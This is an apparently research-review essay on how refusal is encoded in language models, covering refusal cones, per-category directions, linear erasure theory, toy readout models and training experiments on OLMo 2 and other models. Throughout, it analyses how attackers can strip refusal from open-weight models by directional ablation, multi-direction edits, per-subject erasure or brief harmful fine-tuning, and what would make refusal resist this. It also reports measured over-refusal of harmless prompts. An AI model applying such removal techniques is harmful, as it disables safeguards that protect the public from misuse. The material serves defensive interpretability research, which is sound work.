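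But total success rates can rise in the same way without any backups. If each of four directions were essential for refusing a different 20% of prompts, ablating one would end refusal on 20% of the prompts and ablating all four would end it on 80%, even though each prompt depended on only one direction. Telling the two explanations apart requires results for individual prompts. Redundancy would show up as prompts that the model still refuses after each single ablation but answers after the joint one. The redundancy in Gemma 2 2B offered little protection, because the difference in means alone had already reached a success rate of 78.6%.

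Wollschläger and colleagues caution, for both readings, that optimising all the directions towards the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They had produced those responses by ablating or adding the difference in means, so they were searching for other ways to reproduce that direction's effects. A mechanism that leads to a different style of refusal or compliance would have been easier to miss. The researchers also can't rule out that regions of activation space their method did not reach also control refusal.

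Prakash and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, provide more direct evidence of backups. They describe "hydra" features that stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports that the larger Qwen 3 models kept most of their refusals after one direction was removed, but considers the measurement of refusal the main problem with the study. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* points out that removing each additional direction takes away some of the model's capacity, which may be a drawback for the attacker even where removing several directions works better.

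A cone does not hold refusal in place when someone retrains the model, either. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fitted a cone to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned the model on ten synthetic harmful examples. To measure how far the cone's k dimensions had turned, they compared its basis before training, B₀, with a newly fitted basis, Bₜ:

drift = 1 − (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀBₜ) / k

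The drift is 0 if both bases span the same space and 1 if the two spaces are perpendicular. It increased throughout training, while harmful prompts activated the original cone less and less and attacks succeeded more often. This correlation does not prove that refusal was lost because the cone turned. But ten training examples were evidently enough to undo refusal, even though the model had several refusal directions.

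### Eleven reasons to refuse

The experiments so far treat refusal as one behaviour and look for several directions behind it. Another approach is to divide refusal into categories first. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Some of the others cover requests that a model should decline for reasons unrelated to safety: they are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body and a past. The last category consists of harmless requests that look dangerous.

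Sampling noise does not explain the differences between the categories' directions. In Gemma 2 9B, repeated estimates of a category's direction from different prompts had average cosine similarities between 0.96 and 0.99. Similarities between categories ranged from 0.92 (crime and hate speech) to −0.06 (incomplete requests and harmless requests that look dangerous). The directions fell into two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model could not understand or fulfil. The differences can still reflect the subjects of the prompts, because all the estimates for a category come from prompts with the same subject matter.

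All 11 directions made the models refuse more when added, but the headline comparison is less informative than it looks. At the strengths used there, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones whichever direction the researchers added. When a model refuses almost everything, no direction can stand out. Weaker pushes are a better test. At one intermediate strength, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, so equal pushes along different directions certainly did not have equal effects. Yet the trade-off remained similar when the strengths were chosen to produce about the same over-refusal:

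| Direction added to Gemma 2 9B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 100% | 66% |
| Assistance with crime | 98% | 66% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 95% | 65% |

The directions thus seem to move the model along much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, though at different speeds. None of them makes the model refuse many more harmful requests than the others do at the same rate of refusing harmless ones.

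The stated reason for refusing varied more. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing, and when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said it did not understand. With the first direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited the model's limitations, while Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B most often refused on safety grounds.

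#### What ablation left behind

Ablation separated the two groups more clearly than addition did. The researchers tried several ways of estimating one general direction and measured how many previously refused prompts each model then answered. The figures below are for each model's best direction.

| Model | Safety and content-policy refusals removed | Refusals of unclear or unsupported requests removed |
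|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 78.9% | 52.2% |

Joad and colleagues infer that the second group of refusals relies on additional components. That is plausible, but removing refusal can't give a model information or abilities it lacks. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, for example, so an honest answer to that request will still look like a refusal. Most of the leftover refusals also don't protect against misuse. For safety refusals, one direction was nearly enough in two of the three models.

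The results also depended greatly on how the researchers estimated the direction. The paper's summary describes the best directions as mixtures of all 11 categories. That is true for Gemma and Llama, but according to the appendix, the best Qwen direction came from a single general safety collection. That direction removed 87.1% of all refusals, while another estimated from the same collection removed only 12.5%. In Gemma, the corresponding pair removed 75.8% and 1.8%.

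#### Shared and specific features

The refusal categories share a core of sparse-autoencoder features, which may explain why such different directions have such similar effects. At three depths in Gemma, Joad and colleagues ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features for each category by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each depth, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were common to all 11 categories.

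The overlap probably overstates how much the categories share, because many features near the bottom of the 1,000-feature lists may separate the prompts only slightly. However, a smaller test supports the idea of a common core. Adding a direction built from just ten of a category's top features reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while directions built from random features had much weaker effects.

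The feature labels are less reliable. A language model wrote them from the prompts that most activated each feature, and they changed with the data. One feature's label was about requests to write harmful public messages in the combined data, but about unsupported media in another set. The analysis also covers only the token just before the reply, although Zhao and colleagues report that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

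### Smaller directions that feed a dominant one

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, approached the same question through the changes that safety training makes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, and compared its activations before and after. They then fitted the linear map that best predicted the new activations from the old ones:

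x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had not changed the activations, W would be the identity matrix I. The singular vectors of W − I therefore give perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the change. The researchers counted the important directions using an effective rank, the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. With singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the first direction accounts for 100/110, or 91%, so the effective rank is 1 if the chosen share is 90% and 2 if it is 95%.

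The change had low effective rank overall. After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the early layers, rose to a peak and returned to 1 at the last layer. After preference optimisation, it was still rising at the last layer. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Several smaller directions, perpendicular to it, also had some predictive power, but a direction can predict refusal without controlling it.

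Some of the smaller directions corresponded to recognisable features of jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name of the chatbot that a prompt told the model to impersonate. Pan and colleagues traced how such directions contributed to the dominant direction in a later layer. For one handwritten prompt, the largest earlier direction contributed 0.517 and the one for chatbot names 0.094. The one for hypothetical framing contributed −0.108, which means that this framing worked against refusal.

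The directions look more like several inputs to one decision than several separate decisions. When the researchers deleted words that triggered some of the smaller directions from harmful prompts, the trained model refused less often. The dominant direction therefore depended on signals from those smaller directions, which makes them additional points of failure. The method detects only what the additional training changed. If the original model already recognised toxic content, that ability would not appear in W − I, however much refusal depended on it.

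Comparisons across languages suggest a similar structure. *Minionese* (2026) extends the study of cones to prompts in many languages and concludes that refusal across them is effectively one-dimensional. It measures how far each basis direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language, then correlates these profiles between directions. A low correlation would mean that the directions rely on different circuits. Because the cones are fitted to how activations separate and not to the effects of interventions, this is weaker evidence about what controls refusal than the experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues. In the languages where refusal was least reliable, the study attributes the failures to poor detection of harm and concludes that changing the refusal subspace would not fix them.

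## Mathematical limits on spreading a yes-or-no decision

Involving more of a model's features in refusal does not protect it from ablation if every harmful prompt shifts those features by the same amounts. Suppose every harmful prompt raises the same 100 features by 1 each, and the features are perpendicular directions. The shift from harmless to harmful is then the vector s = (1, 1, …, 1), which has 100 entries and length 10. Because this is a single vector, ablating the direction ŝ = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1) removes the whole shift from all 100 features with a rank-one edit.

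The shifts still lie on one line if the features rise by unequal amounts, as long as the proportions are the same for every prompt. Some prompts can also produce the shift twice as strongly without adding a dimension, because 2s lies on the same line as s. Refusal gains dimensions only when different prompts produce different patterns. If every prompt's shift is a mixture of k fixed patterns, the shifts span at most k dimensions, however many features they change.

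For the same reason, the number of neurons or weights involved in refusal doesn't determine how many dimensions it has. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for finding the parts of a network that matter most for refusal. Their top 1% selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet either selection was enough to install refusal. The paper describes refusal as lying in a redundant subspace. But many separate sets of weights can write to the same direction in the residual stream, and ablating that direction would disable all of them. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that disabling 0.1% of MLP activations more than halved refusals in most of the models it tested, but we can't infer the number of directions from that result either.

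### A toy model with several kinds of harm

Now suppose the patterns vary across m equally common groups of harmful prompts, such as fraud, malware and weapons. A prompt from group j activates only feature j, with size a, and harmless prompts leave all m features at zero. The matrix of harmful activations then has m equal singular values, so its stable rank is m, the highest possible with m features.

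The difference in means is r = (a/m, a/m, …, a/m). A prompt from group j has a component of a/√m along r̂, and ablation subtracts a/m from every feature:

feature j: a − a/m = a(1 − 1/m)

every other feature: 0 − a/m = −a/m

Whether the model still refuses depends on how it reads these values. One possible readout adds up all the features. Before ablation it gives a for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. After ablation it gives

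a(1 − 1/m) − (m − 1)(a/m) = 0

so harmful prompts look harmless. Another readout adds up only the positive values, which a network can do with units that replace negative inputs with zero. It also gives a before ablation, but afterwards it still gives a(1 − 1/m).

| Groups (m) | Stable rank | Sum of all features after ablation | Sum of positive parts after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
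| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5a |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.75a |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.875a |

With eight groups and a refusal threshold of 0.5a, the model refuses every harmful prompt after ablation if the readout is nonlinear, and none if it is linear. The activations are the same in both cases. Labunets hypothesises that a higher stable rank makes refusal harder to remove with a single vector. In the toy model, this is true only if the readout is nonlinear.

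If a linear readout had unequal weights, ablating the difference in means might leave some groups above the threshold. Ablating the direction of the readout's weights would still stop it from triggering refusal, whatever the stable rank, because only the component along that direction affects its decision.

The nonlinear readout makes removal harder but not impossible. Ablating all m feature directions sets every score to zero. Ablating fewer does not, because removing any k directions leaves an average score of at least a(1 − k/m). With eight groups, for example, ablating four directions leaves at least half the original score on average. But an attacker who wants help only with fraud can ablate just the fraud feature, which is a rank-one edit.

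Subtracting a from each of the m features on every prompt also defeats the nonlinear readout, without any projection. None of the features is then positive, so the score is zero. The subtraction also moves harmless prompts to −a on every feature, which could disturb any other computation that uses those features. In Llama-3 8B, as described earlier, subtraction raised the prediction loss considerably more than ablation did.

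Finally, the readout produces a single number. If the model writes that number along one fixed direction, one ablation removes it, as with the shared step in the earlier example of five detectors. A nonlinear readout therefore protects only the part of the network before the decision.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. It split the refusal direction into one component for harmful requests and another for self-referential ones. In the middle of the network, ablating a component mainly affected prompts in its own category. Near the end, ablating the component for harmful requests also seemed to affect self-referential prompts, although the estimate was very uncertain. That ablation also changed the wording of refusals from first-person statements such as "I cannot" to third-person warnings about danger. This is consistent with separate detectors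 feeding a shared stage that produces the language of refusal.

### What linear erasure guarantees

The linear half of the toy model is an example of a general theorem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, studied how to remove a concept from a set of activations so that no linear predictor can detect it. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. The activations "linearly guard" the concept if, whichever convex loss function is used, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The theorem states that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

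Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on harmful prompts is at least the loss it would incur by giving its average prediction on all of them. The same holds for harmless prompts. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for each class is its prediction at the class mean. If the two means are equal, so are the average predictions, and always guessing that value does at least as well as the predictor. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that whenever the means differ, some linear predictor beats a constant guess under the loss used to train most classifiers.

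With two classes, the means differ by one vector, r, so a rank-one edit is enough to make them equal. Ordinary directional ablation does this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does it with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes the formula reduces to

h' = h − r × [rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [rᵀΣ⁻¹r]

where μ is the average over all prompts and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes the place of Σ⁻¹.

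The edit moves each activation along r by an amount that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. If activations varied equally in all directions, the edit would be Marshall and colleagues' affine edit with the overall average as the reference point.

A linear rule can still detect some harmful prompts when the theorem's "no linear predictor" guarantee holds. In the toy model with eight groups, ablation leaves feature 1 at 0.875a for the first group, −0.125a for the other seven and 0 for harmless prompts. A rule that flags any prompt with feature 1 below −0.06a would catch seven of the eight groups and no harmless prompts. This is consistent with the theorem because a convex loss penalises the large error on the first group enough to cancel the small successes on the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point that some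 linear scores can still help rank examples when the class means are equal. It adds that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit, but not automatically for new data.

### What the theorem leaves open in a deep network

A transformer applies many nonlinear layers after any edit. Even if the edit makes the means equal at one layer, the next layer can still detect a difference in scatter, as the sum of positive parts does, and write the result along a new direction. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that ablating the difference in means will end refusal.

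Even the last step of a language model, which computes a score for each token with a linear map and then compares the scores, can recover an erased concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove that a classifier with two outputs cannot leak an erased two-class concept, under certain assumptions, but that one with more outputs can. Suppose harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so there is no difference in means to ablate. But a classifier with four outputs can identify a prompt's quadrant, and therefore its class. In a chat model, the two harmful clusters might lead to replies that begin with "I" and "Sorry", and the harmless ones to "Sure" and "Here". This is a constructed example, and trained models may not behave this way.

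Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can erase a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept cryptographically. This gives refusal limited protection, because an attacker only has to defeat the predictor inside the model, not every possible one. With an open-weight model, they can inspect that predictor and edit its output.

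Attackers can also repeat the edit at later layers. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so Belrose and colleagues fit their edits in sequence, recomputing the activations after each edit. If later layers restore a linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts, attackers can use the same procedure to find and remove it there.

### The cost of removing more directions

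In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, five directions are 0.12% of the space and 50 are 1.2%. If a useful feature points in a random direction, ablating k of d dimensions removes on average a share k/d of its squared length, so ablating 50 would shorten it by only about 0.6%. Removing 50 directions instead of one therefore does little more damage to the model, unless those directions carry something it needs.

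An experiment by Belrose and colleagues illustrates the difference. They erased linear information about each word's part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. As a control, they erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

| Model | Loss with no edit | Random subspace erased | Parts of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
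| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |

Losses are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. Random erasure made no visible difference to the two larger models and a small difference to the smallest. Erasing part-of-speech information removed no more dimensions than random erasure did, but it badly damaged all three models.

The damage also depended on the method. An older projection that removes the same linear information without adjusting for correlations between features raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24. A separate test tried to remove information about parts of speech from BERT, an earlier language model. Repeatedly training classifiers and removing their directions took out 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE needed to remove only 17. So even if a crude edit needs many directions or breaks the model, a better edit may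 need fewer directions or do less damage.

Partial overlap also gives limited protection. If a useful feature's direction has a cosine similarity of c with the ablated one, the feature keeps 1 − c² of its signal, by the formula used earlier for cones. That is 75% for a similarity of 0.5 and 19% for 0.9. Refusal would have to lie very close to useful features, or overlap moderately with a great many of them, for ablation to do much damage to the model's other abilities.

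### What resistance would require

Refusal that resists removal would first need a nonlinear readout, because removing a single direction is enough to disable a linear one. Later layers would also have to recompute the decision from evidence that an edit left intact, so that the readout's output doesn't become a single point of failure.

A model can appear to recover from an ablation without recomputing what was removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. They found that many later components oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, even in an unedited model. Suppose a main component adds 10 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Deleting the main component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6, to zero, instead of by 10. Nothing has rebuilt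 the decision, but the smaller drop makes it look as if the rest of the model had made up for part of the loss. Of 81 later directions in the study, 68 responded in proportion to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

In the same experiments, reversing the signal in the one or two most important neurons removed only 53% to 57% of the total effect, which is evidence that the model also reaches the verdict by other routes. To resist removal, refusal would need routes like these, each strong enough to sustain it alone and each relying on a separate signal. The experiments didn't test refusal, and intervening on one or two neurons is weaker than ablating a direction throughout the network.

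Redundancy of this kind raises the number of directions an attacker must remove, but the extra directions take up only a small share of the model's dimensions. To resist removal, refusal must therefore also overlap with features that the attacker wants to keep. Brugere and colleagues note that erasing the linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts would erase refusal too, so a defence that reduces this difference must base refusal on some other structure.

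He and colleagues prove that overlap creates a dilemma for linear erasure. To apply their argument to refusal, suppose that 80% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones concern computer security. Let c₁ be the average activation for security prompts and c₀ the average for all others, and suppose that harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject have the same average. The overall averages of harmful and harmless prompts then differ by

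(0.8c₁ + 0.2c₀) − (0.3c₁ + 0.7c₀) = 0.5(c₁ − c₀)

An edit can make this zero only by making c₁ equal to c₀, which erases the linear signal for the subject. If an edit equalises the overall averages but keeps that signal, harmful and harmless prompts must still differ on average within at least one subject. The attacker therefore either damages the model's understanding of security or leaves some linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the model can use.

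An attacker can avoid the dilemma by making the edit separately within each subject. He and colleagues tested this approach on medical images, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving information about a diagnosis. Equalising the averages separately for patients with and without the diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. The equivalent edit for refusal would need up to one direction per subject, which is feasible for a few dozen subjects.

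The main objection to overlap is that it also harms the developer's own model. In the toy model with eight groups, suppose harmless chemistry questions activate the feature for chemical weapons at 0.6a. A threshold between 0.6a and 0.875a lets the model answer these questions and keeps refusal in place after the difference in means is removed. If the harmless questions reach 0.9a, no threshold does both. A threshold below 0.9a makes the model refuse them, and a threshold above 0.9a fails once the difference in means is removed, because harmful prompts then score only 0.875a.

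In principle, overlap doesn't have to cause over-refusal. In the example with four quadrants, each feature is equally common among harmful and harmless prompts, and only their combination distinguishes the two. The product of the features is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, so the model can refuse all and only the harmful prompts. An attacker can still end refusal by ablating either feature, which makes the product always zero, but the model then loses that feature for every other purpose. The developer would have to train the model to rely on such combinations, and to do so accurately near the boundaries between quadrants, where mistakes lead to over-refusal or to compliance with harmful prompts.

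## Studies of how training concentrates refusal

Training data usually pairs thousands of different harmful requests with nearly the same reply, often one that begins with "I" or an apology. Training on this data does little to push the model toward the varied activation patterns that higher-dimensional refusal would need. Labunets derives how this repetition affects activations during training and tests the result on a small open model. Developers could spread refusal over more directions by rewriting their data if repetition were the whole cause, but rewriting would help much less if gradient training compresses refusal regardless of the wording.

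### How a shared opening word produces a shared direction

Labunets considers only the first token of each written refusal, which often determines whether the reply refuses. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on this token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model gives the token r. Here r no longer stands for the refusal direction.

The model computes its probabilities by taking the dot product of the final activation h with a fixed vector w for each token in its vocabulary, then converting the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is therefore

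g = −w_r + Wp

where Wp is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the vector for the refusal's opening word and away from the words that the model currently expects.

Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "I", (0, 1, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 0, 1) for "Sorry". For one harmful prompt, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9. If the training refusal opens with "I", the push on h is

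(1, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.9, 0) = (0.9, −0.9, 0)

For another prompt, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and the push is (0.7, −0.7, 0), which is smaller but points in the same direction, even if the two prompts have nothing else in common. If the first prompt's refusal opened with "Sorry" instead, the push would be (−0.1, −0.9, 1), whose cosine similarity with the push towards "I" is only 0.42. A second opening adds a dimension, but the pushes still overlap because they all point away from "Sure".

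The formula describes how h should move, but a training step moves h only indirectly, by changing the parameters. For a small step of size η, h moves by about −ηJJᵀg, where the matrix J describes how strongly each parameter affects each entry of h. JJᵀ can change the push's direction and size, and it differs from prompt to prompt. Labunets therefore also measured the actual movement. He took one tiny training step on a single example, recorded the change in activations, and restored the parameters before moving to the next example.

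### Counting the openings

To measure how repetitive a set of refusals is, Labunets builds a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its opening token and zeros elsewhere. Because no row has a 1 in two columns, the columns are perpendicular, and the singular values are the square roots of the number of times each opening occurs. Their squares add up to the number of refusals, N, which gives

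stable rank = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest opening)

| Openings of 80 refusals | Count of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 1 |
| 48 begin with "I" | 48 | 1.67 |
| Four openings, 20 refusals each | 20 | 4 |
| Sixteen openings, 5 refusals each | 5 | 16 |

In the second row, the stable rank could not exceed 1.67 even if the other 32 refusals all had unique openings. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive data set therefore barely raises the stable rank, and a developer would have to make the most common opening rarer.

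The lemma covers only the targets, but the gradient also contains the model's predictions. Labunets tested whether this matters on 80 harmful prompts that OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused with replies beginning with "I". He paired the prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings and computed the gradients without updating the model. The gradients' stable rank at the last layer rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off.

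A simplified case shows why. Suppose the model already predicts "I" with certainty, the written refusals are spread evenly over m other openings, and the vectors for all the openings, including "I", are perpendicular and equally long. Each gradient is then the vector for "I" minus the vector for another opening. Because all the gradients share the vector for "I", their stable rank is only 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.6 for 4 other openings and 1.88 for 16, and stays below 2 however large m is.

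The gradients spread out again further back in the network. Between the last layer and a middle one, their stable rank grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 in all nine settings. Labunets also proves that multiplying by any invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. But the best-fitting linear map that he reports in detail for the 16-opening setting had a κ of 15.4, which would allow a change by a factor of 238 in either direction. The theorem therefore does little to explain the rough doubling, which is an observation about this model.

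A more serious problem is that the gradients of single examples can differ from what the model finally learns. Suppose half the refusals use an opening with the vector (1, 0) and half use one with the vector (0, 1). If the choice is random, the prompt doesn't predict the opening, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. The model can do this by shifting every harmful prompt's activation by the same amount along (1, 1), so the learned shifts have a stable rank of 1 although the targets have a stable rank of 2. If requests about fraud always get the first opening and requests about malware the second, the model has to shift the two groups in different directions, and the learned shifts can have a stable rank of 2. Varied openings thus create varied activations only if the opening depends on the prompt, or if the model memorises which prompt had which opening,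 which is easy with 40 examples but much harder with 40,000.

### Tests on OLMo 2

Labunets compared five released checkpoints of the model on 60 harmful prompts: the base model, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and two later stages. The base model rarely refused, and ablating the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts and ablation had a clear effect, which grew at the later checkpoints. The direction changed little after fine-tuning, staying closely aligned with the final model's direction at every later checkpoint, and the stable rank was also similar.

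This fits the idea that supervised fine-tuning creates the refusal direction and later training preserves it. But the checkpoints differ in data, objective and training length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any stage. It is also weak evidence about the base model, because ablation cannot remove refusals that the model doesn't produce. The base model could already have a direction for harmfulness, which fine-tuning could then connect to the words of a refusal.

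Labunets then compared the refusal direction with the changes in activations caused by single training steps, using prompts from seven collections. Steps towards refusals moved activations towards more refusal on average. Steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way along roughly the same axis. For 60 prompts at a time, both these changes and the differences between harmful activations and the harmless average had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 (the maximum was 60).

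The main axis of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.56 in a middle layer where ablation works well, so the refusal direction accounted for about 31% of the axis's squared length. After subtracting the means, the remaining variation in that layer depended more on which collection the prompts came from than on whether the target was a refusal. At the last layer, though, steps towards refusals matched the variation among harmful prompts better than the other steps did.

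Labunets took all these steps from the finished Instruct model, which already refuses most such prompts. The steps therefore show what one more step would do to a model that already has a refusal direction. The steps that first produced that direction started from a different model and may have moved its activations differently.

#### Choosing prompts with different refusals

Labunets then asked whether ablation has less effect when refusals open in more varied ways. He first left the model unchanged and assembled nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which it refused. The data set's written refusals to these prompts had a single opening in the first set and up to 16 in the last. Activations on the harmful prompts had a higher stable rank in the sets with more openings, mainly in the middle and later layers. In the sets with a higher stable rank, ablating the difference in means increased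 harmful replies less and reduced refusals slightly less.

The model was the same throughout, so only the prompts can explain these differences. Requests whose written refusals open with different words probably also differ in subject and phrasing, and either difference would spread out their activations and make a single average direction fit them less well. The model's own refusals also had far fewer distinct openings than the written ones, which is how a model that has learned one habitual opening would behave. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that varied training data leads to varied internal patterns.

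#### Changing the training data

In the last experiment, Labunets changed the training. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the Instruct model normally answers, with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in equal numbers. He fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version. He stopped each copy at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the time, because copies that refuse at different rates would be hard to compare.

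Copies with more openings again had a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals after ablation. Labunets also tracked the effect of ablation during training for two of the copies. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by at most 37.5 with 16. Both figures are multiples of 1/40, so they probably refer to the 40 training questions, which would make the difference seven questions. That difference is too small to be convincing alone, but the copies at the matched checkpoints showed the same trend.

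In both copies, ablation had its largest effect around the time refusals first reached their peak, and the effect shrank with further training. Vulnerability to ablation therefore depends on the length of training as well as on the wording. Labunets regards the matched checkpoints as comparing the copies near their weakest points, although the copies took different numbers of steps to get there.

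This is the only one of Labunets's experiments in which he controlled how varied the openings were, and it was small. It used one model with a billion parameters and harmless questions in English. The model already had a refusal direction, so the new refusals could partly reuse it. In every experiment, he estimated the direction from the same prompts he tested it on. This favours the attacker, who in practice would want a direction that works on new requests.

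Labunets did not try to ablate several directions together. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions instead of one, a rank-three edit might remove it just as well, and the weaker effect of ablating a single direction would mean only slightly more work for the attacker. The earlier toy model of readouts showed that even this much protection requires a nonlinear readout. The derivation also covers only supervised fine-tuning and only the first token, so it leaves out preference optimisation and any contribution from the later words of longer refusals. Labunets thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

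### How much the shared wording explains

Pairing harmless prompts with the same refusals used for harmful ones can separate the effect of repeated wording from the effect of harmful prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* to check their account of over-refusal. They formed three groups of 200 examples: harmful prompts with their refusals, harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals in shuffled order, and the same harmless prompts with helpful answers.

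For each example, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss over the whole response with respect to the parameters they were training, whereas Labunets looked at activations and the first token. They measured concentration as the ten largest singular values' share of the sum of squared singular values. If 200 gradients were spread evenly over 200 directions, the top ten would account for 5%. The second column of figures gives the share after subtracting each group's average gradient.

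| Prompts and responses | Share in the top ten directions | Share after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless, refused | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless, answered | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals raised the concentration from 29% to 57% for the same harmless prompts, so repeated wording matters, as Labunets predicts. Switching to harmful prompts while keeping the same refusals raised it by another 21 points. The refusals account for 28 of the 49 points (57%) between the first row and the last.

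After the average gradient is removed, the first and last rows differ by 35 points. The refusals account for only 8 of those points, or 23%, a much smaller share than before. So the refusals' shared wording mostly contributes a single common direction, whereas harmful prompts also concentrate what is left of the gradients after the average is removed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts and refusals interact to produce the extra concentration. The three groups don't quite establish this, because none of them pairs harmful prompts with helpful answers. Harmful test prompts often resemble one another (many are short commands to write or explain something illegal), so their gradients might be concentrated with any response. Shuffling also left the harmless prompts with refusals written for other requests, while each harmful prompt kept a refusal that suited it. The model also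 already refuses the harmful prompts, so its errors on them are small and may be more uniform than its errors on questions it would normally answer.

Even with these reservations, the control suggests that repetitive wording is not the whole explanation. In the last row, ordinary helpful answers to a mixture of questions put 29% into ten directions, almost six times the even share, so gradients in this model are fairly concentrated even without refusals.

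The study also contains some evidence that refusal gradients have more than one useful dimension. To reduce over-refusal, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. During training, they removed from the borderline prompts' gradients any part along the gradients for harmful prompts. On five collections of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, ordinary fine-tuning led the model to answer 85.5% on average. Removing only the mean harmful gradient raised this to 86.2%, and removing the top ten directions raised it to 87.4%. The extra nine directions apparently affected refusal too, although the gain of about one point is modest.

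### Twelve models trained on the same data

Refusal's low dimension could also be an accident of particular training runs. A network starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order, and a different start might produce a more distributed form of refusal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) test this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They began with three base models, each with a billion parameters, that had been pretrained separately on the same text. They gave each model the same post-training four times, with the examples in a different order each time, then estimated and ablated a refusal direction in each of the twelve resulting models.

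Ablation at least doubled the share of plainly harmful requests that the models did not refuse. When the researchers used the best direction for each model, the share grew by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3. They also tried taking the direction from the same place in the network for all twelve models. The table shows the range across the four models from each pretraining run.

| Pretraining run | Not refused before ablation | Best direction for each model ablated | Direction from a fixed place ablated |
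|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22–25% | 95–97% | 43–51% |
| Second | 28–30% | 80–98% | 92–95% |
| Third | 27–28% | 88–98% | 90–95% |

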